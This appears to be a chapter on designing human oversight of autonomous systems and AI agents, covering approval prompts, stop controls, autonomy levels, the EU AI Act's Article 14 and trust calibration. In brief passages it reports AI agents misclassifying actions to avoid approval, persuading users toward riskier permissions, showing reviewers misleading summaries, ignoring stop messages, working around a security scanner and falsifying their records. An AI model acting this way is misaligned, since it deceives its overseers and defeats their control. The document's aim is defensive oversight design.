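Something also has to detect such departures. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) suggests using automated judges to track whether an agent has met the requirements set during planning and what it has assumed along the way. The researchers simulated this part of the system in their experiment, and they acknowledge that real software might make mistakes the simulation did not.

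The plan or summary may be misleading. *The Singapore Consensus* cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks that could show reviewers harmless-looking summaries or wear them down with requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system carries out. A partial defence is to make each approval valid only for the exact action shown on the screen.

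### Asking only about consequential actions

Under the approval rule, the system should ask only about actions that could do serious harm. The operator then has fewer prompts to answer, but somebody has to decide beforehand which actions those are.

In Yan's experiment, 113 participants with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, and a second left the review to an AI model. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

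The third group had fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the overreach. The people who approved every action stopped about 20 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), and the AI reviewer stopped about 15 points more (3 to 26). The standing rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions still went through the prompts that the rules were meant to replace. Of the 148 overreaching actions that got through, people had approved 133 at the time, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

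This finding fits poorly with the idea that people judge prompts better when they see fewer of them. The people who set rules may have felt they had already dealt with the danger. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, and if so, the experiment could not show the main benefit of reducing them. Participants also had many bad actions to find, since 39% of the actions were overreach. In Anthropic's test, where each session contained a single dangerous command, people caught only 13.6% of these commands.

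Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the experiment which feature weakened protection. It does show that giving people standing rules is not enough to make them settle decisions in advance. A designer could set "never" as the default for actions that users rarely need.

Sorting can fail as well. In Zhang and colleagues' chat experiment, the detector missed about one in six of the messages that revealed something sensitive. An agent that does its own sorting may also classify an action as harmless in order to avoid asking for permission, so it is safer to have a separate program do the sorting.

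### Adjusting freedom during the work

How likely an operator is to catch an error depends on the person and the time of day. In *Evaluating Trade-Offs of Human Involvement in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Garlan and colleagues argue that operators' involvement should adapt to their training, attention and ability, an approach called adjustable autonomy. For example, if Nina has accepted her last thirty prompts in under two seconds each, the program could hold large payments until the morning or send them to Ruth.

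The operator has to know which setting is active, which takes training and attention. This can fail, as it did when the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) mention a simpler option, in which the operator switches between a few modes with different safety margins.

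If a system asks for approval less often when its operator is busy, it may ask least often in an emergency, when the operator is busiest. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. It is therefore safer to let a system reduce its own freedom to act without asking, but to let only a person increase it.

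### A dependable way to stop the system

A stop control requires little of the operator until something goes wrong. The operator then has to notice the problem, decide to stop the system and do it in time. Stopping can also leave work half finished. If the payment program halts between sending money and recording the payment, somebody may pay the invoice twice.

An agent may not follow a message telling it to stop, because the message is only another instruction, as the researcher with the inbox discovered. A dependable stop cuts off the agent's power, passwords or network access from outside. The company should test it in the middle of a real job and check the state of the work afterwards.

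The stop has to be automatic where a person would react too slowly. Hobbs and colleagues describe "run time assurance", in which a separate monitor checks particular safety properties and intervenes if necessary, for example by switching to a backup controller. The tilt check on Mars rovers works similarly. Such a monitor catches only the dangers its designers specified.

### Five roles for the user

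Feng and colleagues combine these arrangements into five levels, each named after the user's role. They use "operator" more narrowly than usual, to mean only a user who directs the work personally.

| Level and role | What the user does | How the user controls the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request | Keeps full control of the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks | Edits the agent's work or takes over at any time |
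| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves problems and signs off consequential actions | Accepts or rejects what the agent proposes |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log | Has only an emergency off-switch |

They illustrate the levels with an agent asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, the agent asks which literature to explore further. At level 4, it chooses the report's format itself and asks only for confirmation. At level 5, it delivers the finished report.

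The objection to levels of autonomy also applies to these roles, since one job may include several kinds of action. The roles work better when assigned to individual functions. For example, Nina can be an approver for new suppliers and an observer for the rent.

Feng and colleagues attach open questions to each level. Many of these suggest evidence that a developer should have before moving the user to the next role:

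- Before a user goes from operator to collaborator, the agent should be able to finish the tasks it is given, report when it is stuck, and hand over cleanly when the user takes control.
- A consultant may no longer be able to take over. The agent should therefore plan long jobs well, ask at useful moments, and carry each correction through to everything that depends on it.
- Before the user becomes an approver, the developer should show that the system reliably recognises consequential actions, and that users reject bad ones planted among the prompts.
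- Before the user becomes an observer, tests should show that approvals no longer improve the results, that monitoring reveals trouble early enough, and that the off-switch works.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make possible exceptions for closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and for work so complex that a user would introduce errors by intervening. The second exception needs care, because a user who can't follow the work can't tell when to press the off-switch.

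One proposed way to measure an agent's level of autonomy is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, testers repeat the tasks with approvals from a user, then with advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its level.

This procedure measures self-sufficiency, although Feng and colleagues insist that autonomy is a separate design choice. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks alone could qualify for level 5 even if it breaks into the payroll account in the other 5%. The result can set an upper limit on what the agent may do without asking, but the developer also needs to test whether the agent stays within its authorised scope.

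Feng and colleagues also want independent bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and the certifier would run its own private tests. A low level would not prove that the agent is safe because, as they point out, an agent that needs only one routine approval to do something dangerous poses a similar risk to one that needs none.

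### Extending freedom in stages

Hobbs and colleagues developed the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) levels for the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office. The levels rate a system's readiness on a scale from 1 to 9 and people's trust in it on a second scale. Comparing the two ratings indicates whether people trust the system more or less than its readiness justifies.

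Their worked example is a hypothetical spacecraft that learns to dock with another by trial and reward:

| Level | What the team tests or does for readiness | Who must find the performance acceptable for trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares designs and considers risks, before writing code | The designer, for the concept |
| 2 | Simulates the spacecraft as a single point | The designer, who must also understand the performance |
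| 3 | Simulates movement and rotation in three dimensions, and compares safety monitors | A tester |
| 4 | Uses a detailed virtual replica that includes physical contact | A tester, in varied conditions that include likely errors |
| 5 | Runs the full mission in real time on a ground-based stand-in | An operator, in simulation |
| 6 | Tests the actual flight hardware with normal and abnormal inputs | An operator, in a relevant environment |
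| 7 | Flies a real satellite that practises with a simulated partner | An operator, in the operational environment |
| 8 | Docks two real spacecraft, with permission before each phase | An operator, in varied conditions that include known causes of error |
| 9 | Completes successful missions for several programmes, under continuous monitoring | The whole community of operators, in varied conditions |

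From level 2 upwards, the people in the last column must also understand the performance. At level 7, a collision is impossible because one of the spacecraft is simulated. Between levels 7 and 8, a team could keep two real satellites 50 kilometres apart while both behave as if they were one kilometre apart. At level 8, the spacecraft works out what it would do in each phase and waits for permission.

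NASA introduced AEGIS, software that selects rocks for a rover's instruments to examine, in a similar way. Engineers first loaded it onto Opportunity in December 2009, when the rover had been on Mars for almost six years. Its main mission was over, so the team could accept more risk. They let AEGIS carry out more and more of the planning steps before they allowed it to make an observation. Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016, and Perseverance had it for its primary mission.

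Nina's company could use the same method. For a month, the program would prepare payments without sending them while Nina paid the invoices by hand, and the company would compare the two sets of payments. This means doing the work twice. The comparison also can't show whether Nina will check the payments once the program sends them, so a later stage has to test the operator as well.

The STAR levels are a proposal, and Hobbs and colleagues ask for reports of how well they work in practice. The trust scale measures whether operators accept a system, and that acceptance can be mistaken, as it was among Patriot's crews. A high trust score therefore justifies giving a system more freedom only if its readiness score is also high, and the readiness tests have to cover the conditions in which it will operate.

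### When to withdraw freedom

A designer should withdraw a system's freedom when the evidence for granting it no longer applies. Hobbs and colleagues summarise a scale for machine learning, from level 0 to level 9, that returns a system to level 7 after any change made in response to monitoring or user feedback. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a new tool or environment can invalidate a certificate, although minor updates might get a faster review. The faster review is sensible for software that changes every week, as long as someone other than the developer decides which updates are minor.

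Errors are another reason to bring back approval, and the company can set the threshold in advance. Suppose the payment program's known error rate is 0.1% and the company audits 500 payments chosen at random. If that rate still holds, the company should find an average of half an error, and would find three or more only about 1.4% of the time. Three errors would be a good reason to bring back approval for that kind of payment while the company investigates.

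The threshold for restricting the program should be stricter when it oversteps its authority. One attempt to enter the payroll account should be enough, even if it fails, because the next version may succeed. The company should also restrict the program if Nina starts to miss planted errors or if the stop control fails a test. In both cases, the program may be as good as ever, but the company has lost a safeguard that justified letting the program act without asking.

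### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build the measures in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

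- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

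Article 14 does not say which actions need approval beforehand, so designers have to decide that. The duty on automation bias is also weak by itself, because Nina could know all about the bias and still have only ten minutes for forty prompts. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that a duty about awareness is difficult to enforce.

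Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The Omnibus also removed machinery, including robot lawnmowers, from the products that the high-risk rules cover directly.

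Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for as long as its design stays much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

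Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He argues that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to a human reviewer without fixing the algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on low-level staff instead of the people who chose the system. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review.

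The approval rule supports part of this criticism. If an algorithm makes errors in 5% of cases and its reviewer catches 13.6% of those errors, 4.3% of decisions are still wrong. The reviewer has made little difference, but the promise of a review may be the only reason the agency adopted the algorithm.

A weak check can still be worth its cost. With *e* at 1% and a possible loss of $10,000, a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors saves an average of $13.60 per review, and each review costs $2. Removing the reviewer would make things worse unless the agency also improved or abandoned the algorithm. Green's evidence is also about government decisions, and it can be harder to tell whether one of those was right than whether a payment went to the wrong account.

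The AI Act partly answers Green's objection that human oversight legitimises bad systems, because it doesn't allow oversight to replace other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that high-risk systems must also meet requirements on risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain despite these measures. It also requires oversight to be effective, so putting a person in front of a screen should not be enough. But if regulators accept a training certificate as proof of effectiveness, Green's objection will still stand.

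The Act does less about blame. An overseer with a stop button is an obvious person to blame, as the Patriot officer found when an Army board recommended reprimanding him. It would be fairer to ask first who decided how many cases the overseer had to handle, how much time each one got and what the screen showed.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then let the public review its case. This would be slow, and it is unclear when to repeat the process for software that is updated often. But it would put the burden of proof on the agency before any staff member had to answer for a decision. An agency could supply some of the evidence by planting wrong recommendations in a trial and publishing how many its staff caught.

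## Helping operators understand, predict and redirect a system

Suppose Nina's company has settled what its payment program may do without approval. One afternoon a £4,000 payment to a supplier is marked only "pending". The program may be waiting for the bank, a missing document or Nina. After an hour she gives up and pays the supplier by hand. The next morning the program sends the payment too, so the supplier receives £8,000 in total.

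The program could make the payment and had permission to, and Nina was paying attention. But she couldn't see why the payment had stopped and didn't know that the program would try again. This case belongs in the corner of the chart that Bradshaw and colleagues label "not well understood". Greater ability can make this problem worse. Nina can easily learn that a program sends every payment at noon. If the program instead weighs discounts, bank hours and the account balance, it will choose better times, but she can't guess them.

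### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out a method for avoiding such problems. The method starts from how the person and the machine depend on each other while they work, whereas designers often divide a job into tasks, give each one to a person or a machine, and have the person monitor the machine. The dependence is "hard" when one party can't do the job without the other, and "soft" when help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. A neighbour who mentions that it has started to rain gives the mower's owner soft help.

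Accepting help creates new needs. In one of their examples, a blind person relies on a guide dog to find a safe path, and then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Johnson and colleagues group such needs under three requirements:

- Observability means that each party can see and interpret the relevant facts about the other's status and about what the other knows of the task and surroundings.
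- Predictability means that each party acts predictably enough for the other to rely on this when planning.
- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does, by commands, suggestions or warnings, and can take direction in turn.

A message reading "Bank closed, will send at 9 a.m." and a cancel button would have met all three requirements for Nina. The requirements also apply in the other direction. If the program had been able to detect that she had paid by hand, it could have cancelled its own payment.

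### An interdependence analysis for opening a door

To find out what each party needs, designers fill in an interdependence analysis table. They break the job into subtasks, list what each one requires, and rate everyone involved both as a performer and as a helper. Johnson and colleagues use four colours:

| Colour | As performer | As helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
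| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Can contribute but needs help | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A robot from a 2001 thesis by Fong illustrates the method. The robot could avoid obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive through them, so it rates yellow. A person could judge better, but to help, the person has to see the obstacle, the robot has to ask reliably before it goes on, and the answer has to change its route. Fong's robot showed the operator a picture with a yes-or-no question on a handheld computer. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

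*Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (Calvert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) analyses how an operator teaches Nadia, a humanoid robot, to open a door with a lever handle. The table below simplifies the paper's charts and arranges them by subtask.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can assist | What the operator must see | What the operator must be able to change |
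|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the handle | Robot, from a visual marker, but not precisely | Operator | The robot's estimate, drawn over its view of the door | The estimate |
| Choose where to stand | Operator | Robot, by showing what it could reach | The robot at the chosen spot, including any collision | The spot |
| Walk there | Robot | Operator, by judging the result | Where the robot has stopped | The destination |
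| Grasp and turn the handle | Robot, once the operator has positioned its hand | Operator | The planned grasp, and whether it is likely to work | The position of the hand |
| Judge whether the latch has opened | Operator | Robot, by showing its camera view | The door and the handle | Whether to go on, adjust or try again |

The robot must in turn receive everything in the last column, in a form it can act on.

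Filling in the table shows where the interface falls short. The robot's three-dimensional picture of the room was a noisy scatter of points, and its head camera didn't show the hand's position accurately enough, so the operator had to go and look at the door. Nobody could tell beforehand whether a grasp would work. After a failure, the operator sometimes pushed on the lever and the robot's hand to feel the forces involved, which is reasonable in a laboratory but not when the robot is somewhere dangerous, such as a burning building.

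In the second row, the robot planned its footsteps and walked reliably, but the operator chose the destination without knowing whether the robot would hit something or be able to reach the handle from there. A collision could make it fall. The operator needed this information, not better walking software, so Calvert and colleagues marked two functions as missing: a preview of the robot at its destination and a calculation of what it could reach.

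A later version of the interface, described in *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2024), has such a preview. A transparent robot on the operator's screen makes the coming movements before the real one does. The operator can play back the preview and correct a movement before the robot makes it.

In 2023 the operator needed 33 minutes to teach Nadia to push open a door and walk through, after which the robot did it alone in 35 seconds. By 2024 the robot took 20 to 30 seconds to get through various types of door. Calvert and colleagues describe this as many times faster than their laboratory's earlier methods. They attribute the gain partly to the interface and partly to faster joints, better arms, overlapping movements and quicker image processing. Their results don't show how much the preview contributed.

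### A script that the operator couldn't check

Johnson and colleagues tried their method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot to perform tasks such as attaching a hose to a tap. The researchers' team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. The replays kept failing. The robot couldn't check its grasp, and automating the whole sequence had removed the operator's chance to do so.

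The team then let the operator step through the script with a preview of each action. This made the robot observable and predictable, but a bad grasp still meant abandoning the script and recording a new one. The final version also let the operator edit, repeat or skip a step. In the five hose runs of the contest, the team used 50 scripts, and only half ran without intervention. Eight failed at their task, and the operator recovered from all eight failures.

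The team also kept a control for setting individual joints, though operators used it for only 1% of arm commands. They gave the rest by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. Without the joint control, the team would have failed three of the five runs. How often operators use a control is therefore a poor guide to whether a designer can safely remove it.

The team won with 52 points out of 60. The runner-up scored 39, although both teams' robots fell 12 times, which fits the winning researchers' view that they won by recovering well from trouble. But the contest wasn't a controlled experiment, so the winners may simply have had better software or a better operator. The explanation for the win also comes from the winners themselves.

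The operators were also specialists. The 2026 thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* still uses coactive design for its supervision interfaces, and its system is meant for experts, so Nina would need a simpler screen.

### Robots that report how well they expect to do

An operator can also learn a system's limits from the system itself. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive automatically, or abort the task, and could switch at any time. The task failed if the robot drove into a crater. The map showed only the goal, the robot's immediate surroundings and the places it had already explored.

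Before each task, the robot's software simulated the drive 100 times and weighed the good results against the bad ones. The screen then showed one of five ratings of the robot's confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw ratings based on these simulations, while others saw ratings chosen at random. Everyone also did some tasks without any rating. The researchers gave some people a robot that drove well and others one that made about half its moves at random.

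People failed significantly fewer tasks with informed reports than with none (p < 0.0001). Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and report its size as 0.22 (Cramér's V), but their test statistic and number of tasks give about 0.15, which is small. The test also appears to treat every task as independent, although each person did several, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. People also aborted more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been aborted missions rather than successes. That can still be worthwhile because an aborted mission leaves the robot intact.

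Trust barely changed. Participants with informed reports rated the robot slightly more capable (p = 0.06) and more reliable (p = 0.25), but neither difference was significant. The abstract describes these as small increases in trust. By comparison, giving people a robot that drove well raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation.

The researchers also measured reliance, by comparing how many moves the robot and the participant made:

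$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{\text{robot's moves} - \text{participant's moves}}{\text{robot's moves} + \text{participant's moves}}$$

The result is 1 if the robot does all the driving, −1 if the participant does, and 0.5 if the robot makes 30 moves and the participant makes 10. As the researchers had hoped, participants drove more of the way themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" report than after a better one. However, they tended to follow the reports whether or not these were accurate, so an inaccurate self-report can lead an operator to rely on a system too much or too little.

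The reports also came only once, before the drive. On a longer job they would go out of date, as a mower's "good" rating would if it started to rain an hour later.

### Robots that ask for help

When a system asks for help, the operator doesn't have to work out when to step in. Mangalindan and Srivastava tested this with the shelf-picking robot whose supervisors also had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball. The robot could stop and ask the supervisor to collect an object with the joystick. In the first experiment, it asked at random in 30% of difficult collections and 10% of easy ones. Average trust after a request was 7.0 on the 11-point scale, between the averages after a success and after a failure. Trust was lowest, at 6.2, after the supervisor interrupted the robot.

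The researchers conclude that asking for help can increase trust. Their own model gives a more limited result. In it, each trial keeps 92% of the previous trust and then adds an amount that depends on what happened:

| Event in a difficult collection | Amount added | New trust, starting from 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds alone | +0.78 | 7.2 |
| Robot asks for help | +0.52 | 7.0 |
| Robot fails | −0.43 | 6.0 |

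Each trial takes away 8% of the supervisor's current trust and a request for help adds 0.52, so a request raises trust only when trust is below about 6.5. When a supervisor has average trust, a request mainly avoids the loss of trust that a failure would cause.

Mangalindan and Srivastava then calculated when the robot should ask. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked, none if the supervisor interrupted, and lost 4 if it failed. The robot succeeded in 75% of difficult collections, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. That is more than the 1 point for asking. If *r* is the chance of an interruption, and leaving aside the points for following the ball, asking becomes the better choice when:

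$$1.25\,(1-r) < 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r > 0.2$$

Under the resulting policy, the robot never asked about easy collections. It asked about difficult ones when the supervisor seemed to be neglecting the ball or to have little trust in the robot.

Five people tried this policy and a policy under which the robot never asked, with 30 collections under each. The median score was 65.75 with the new policy and 57 without it, and total interruptions fell from 23 to 16. The sample was very small, and the researchers report no significance test. Some of the fall in interruptions is automatic, because nobody can interrupt a robot that has already stopped to ask. The experiment can't show an effect on trust, because the researchers estimated trust from participants' behaviour instead of using participants' own ratings.

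This policy would be a poor remedy for over-trust. The robot asks when the supervisor is suspicious and carries on when the supervisor is trusting, so the people most likely to miss a mistake would get the fewest requests. That makes sense for avoiding needless interruptions, but for oversight, the requests should depend on how likely and how serious an error is, as with the approval rules.

### A responsive robot that people trusted more

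An interface can also raise trust without making the system better at its job. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people solved two puzzles with a small talking robot that no human was secretly controlling. In the first, participants had five minutes to identify a culprit among 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In the second, they searched technical logs for a missing robot's location, which their robot partner didn't know either.

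The neutral version of the robot gave basic guidance and otherwise helped only when asked. The other version responded to signs of hesitation or frustration, offered help unprompted, and praised participants with remarks such as "You're asking great questions!" It encouraged participants in 36% of exchanges, while the neutral version never did.

| Average result | Neutral robot (10 people) | Responsive robot (14 people) | p-value |
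|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first questionnaire (0–100) | 39 | 67 | 0.004 |
| Trust, second questionnaire (0–100) | 59 | 77 | 0.022 |
| Task accuracy | 60% | 66% | 0.47 |

Participants trusted the responsive robot much more, but accuracy did not reliably improve. The study had so few participants that accuracy with the responsive robot could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points lower to 25 points higher, so it doesn't show that responsiveness had no effect on performance.

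The study also doesn't show that the extra trust was undeserved. When Heron and Lau coded the conversations, they found helpful guidance in 84% of the responsive robot's exchanges, compared with 68% of the neutral robot's. Participants may have noticed that they were getting better help. Heron and Lau also left out five of the 29 sessions because speech recognition had largely failed, and they say this may have inflated the effect. They didn't assign replacement participants at random.

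Even so, the study shows how operators could come to trust a robot more without it becoming more reliable. Praise doesn't help them predict whether the robot's next answer will be right. If Nina's program greeted her with "Another great day's work!", she might like it more and check it less, but it would make just as many mistakes.

### How to tell whether calibration has improved

A rise in trust can be good or bad, depending on whether people trusted the system too little or too much before. Accurate reports should make people trust a robot more on tasks it can do and less on tasks it can't. These changes may cancel out, leaving average trust the same even though it is better calibrated. The flat trust ratings in Conlon and colleagues' experiment are therefore not evidence that the reports failed.

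A better measure compares what people do when the system is right with what they do when it is wrong. Suppose the company tests three versions of Nina's screen, each with 1,000 payments, of which ten contain planted errors:

| Version | Correct payments accepted | Wrong payments accepted | Difference | All payments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% (7 of 10) | 20 points | 89.8% |
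| With friendly messages | 98% | 90% (9 of 10) | 8 points | 97.9% |
| With changed bank details highlighted | 95% | 30% (3 of 10) | 65 points | 94.4% |

Both new versions increase reliance, and both might score higher on a trust questionnaire. Only the last column but one separates them. Friendly messages make Nina worse at telling good payments from bad, while the highlighting makes her much better at it. (The figures are invented, and a real test would need more than ten errors.)

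Heron and Lau could apply the same test by having both robots give some wrong answers and counting how many participants act on them. Conlon and colleagues came closer by using both a good and a poor driver. But they present the effects of driving and of reports separately, so a reader can't tell whether informed reports widened the gap in trust between the two drivers.

### What transparency costs

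If each of Nina's forty prompts came with an explanation that took 20 seconds to read, she would need over 13 minutes to read them all. Omar had ten minutes before the bank's deadline. Mangalindan and Srivastava note that earlier research often found that giving people more information raised their trust but could also add to their workload. An explanation that nobody has time to read may do harm if its presence alone reassures people.

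Johnson and colleagues therefore advise designers to provide only as much observability, predictability and directability as the job needs. Nadia's interface follows this advice by showing the distance between the robot's hand and its target as one number instead of three, so the operator can see at a glance whether a movement is on track. The operator loses some detail about the direction of the error, but can find it in the three-dimensional view.

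A true explanation can mislead. A program that pays the office rent by copying last month's amount could explain each payment with "Matches previous rent". That sounds reassuring, but it would still be true in a month when the rent went up and the payment was wrong. Showing the amount on the landlord's invoice next to the payment would be more useful, because the two figures would differ when the program was wrong. Designers can test any explanation by asking whether it would look different if the system had made a mistake.

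A system's reports about itself are particularly vulnerable because the fault that causes an error may also distort the report. If a robot plans a route through a crater that is missing from its map, 100 simulated drives on the same map will all succeed, and the robot will report high confidence. An independent check, such as a separate sensor, is a better safeguard than a more detailed report.

### Transparency and AI agents

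Recent evidence on AI agents supports making their plans and actions visible, but not relying on visibility to correct over-trust. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than permission prompts, which suggests that people use information when it comes while they can still change the work. Anyone who read the reasoning of OpenAI's long-running model could also have seen it working around a security scanner.

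Most testers in Anthropic's 2026 experiment approved a dangerous command, even though they could see all of it and could have rejected it. A clearer warning might help people who don't recognise the danger, but it would also be one more thing to read.

An agent's account of its own work can also be false. Some of the Hugging Face agents, for example, falsified parts of the record. An operator who relied on those records would have learned more about most of the agents but been misled about some that most needed watching. Companies can reduce this risk by having a separate program log every command and network connection in a place the agent can't change. Nina could then compare what the payment program reports with what the bank received.
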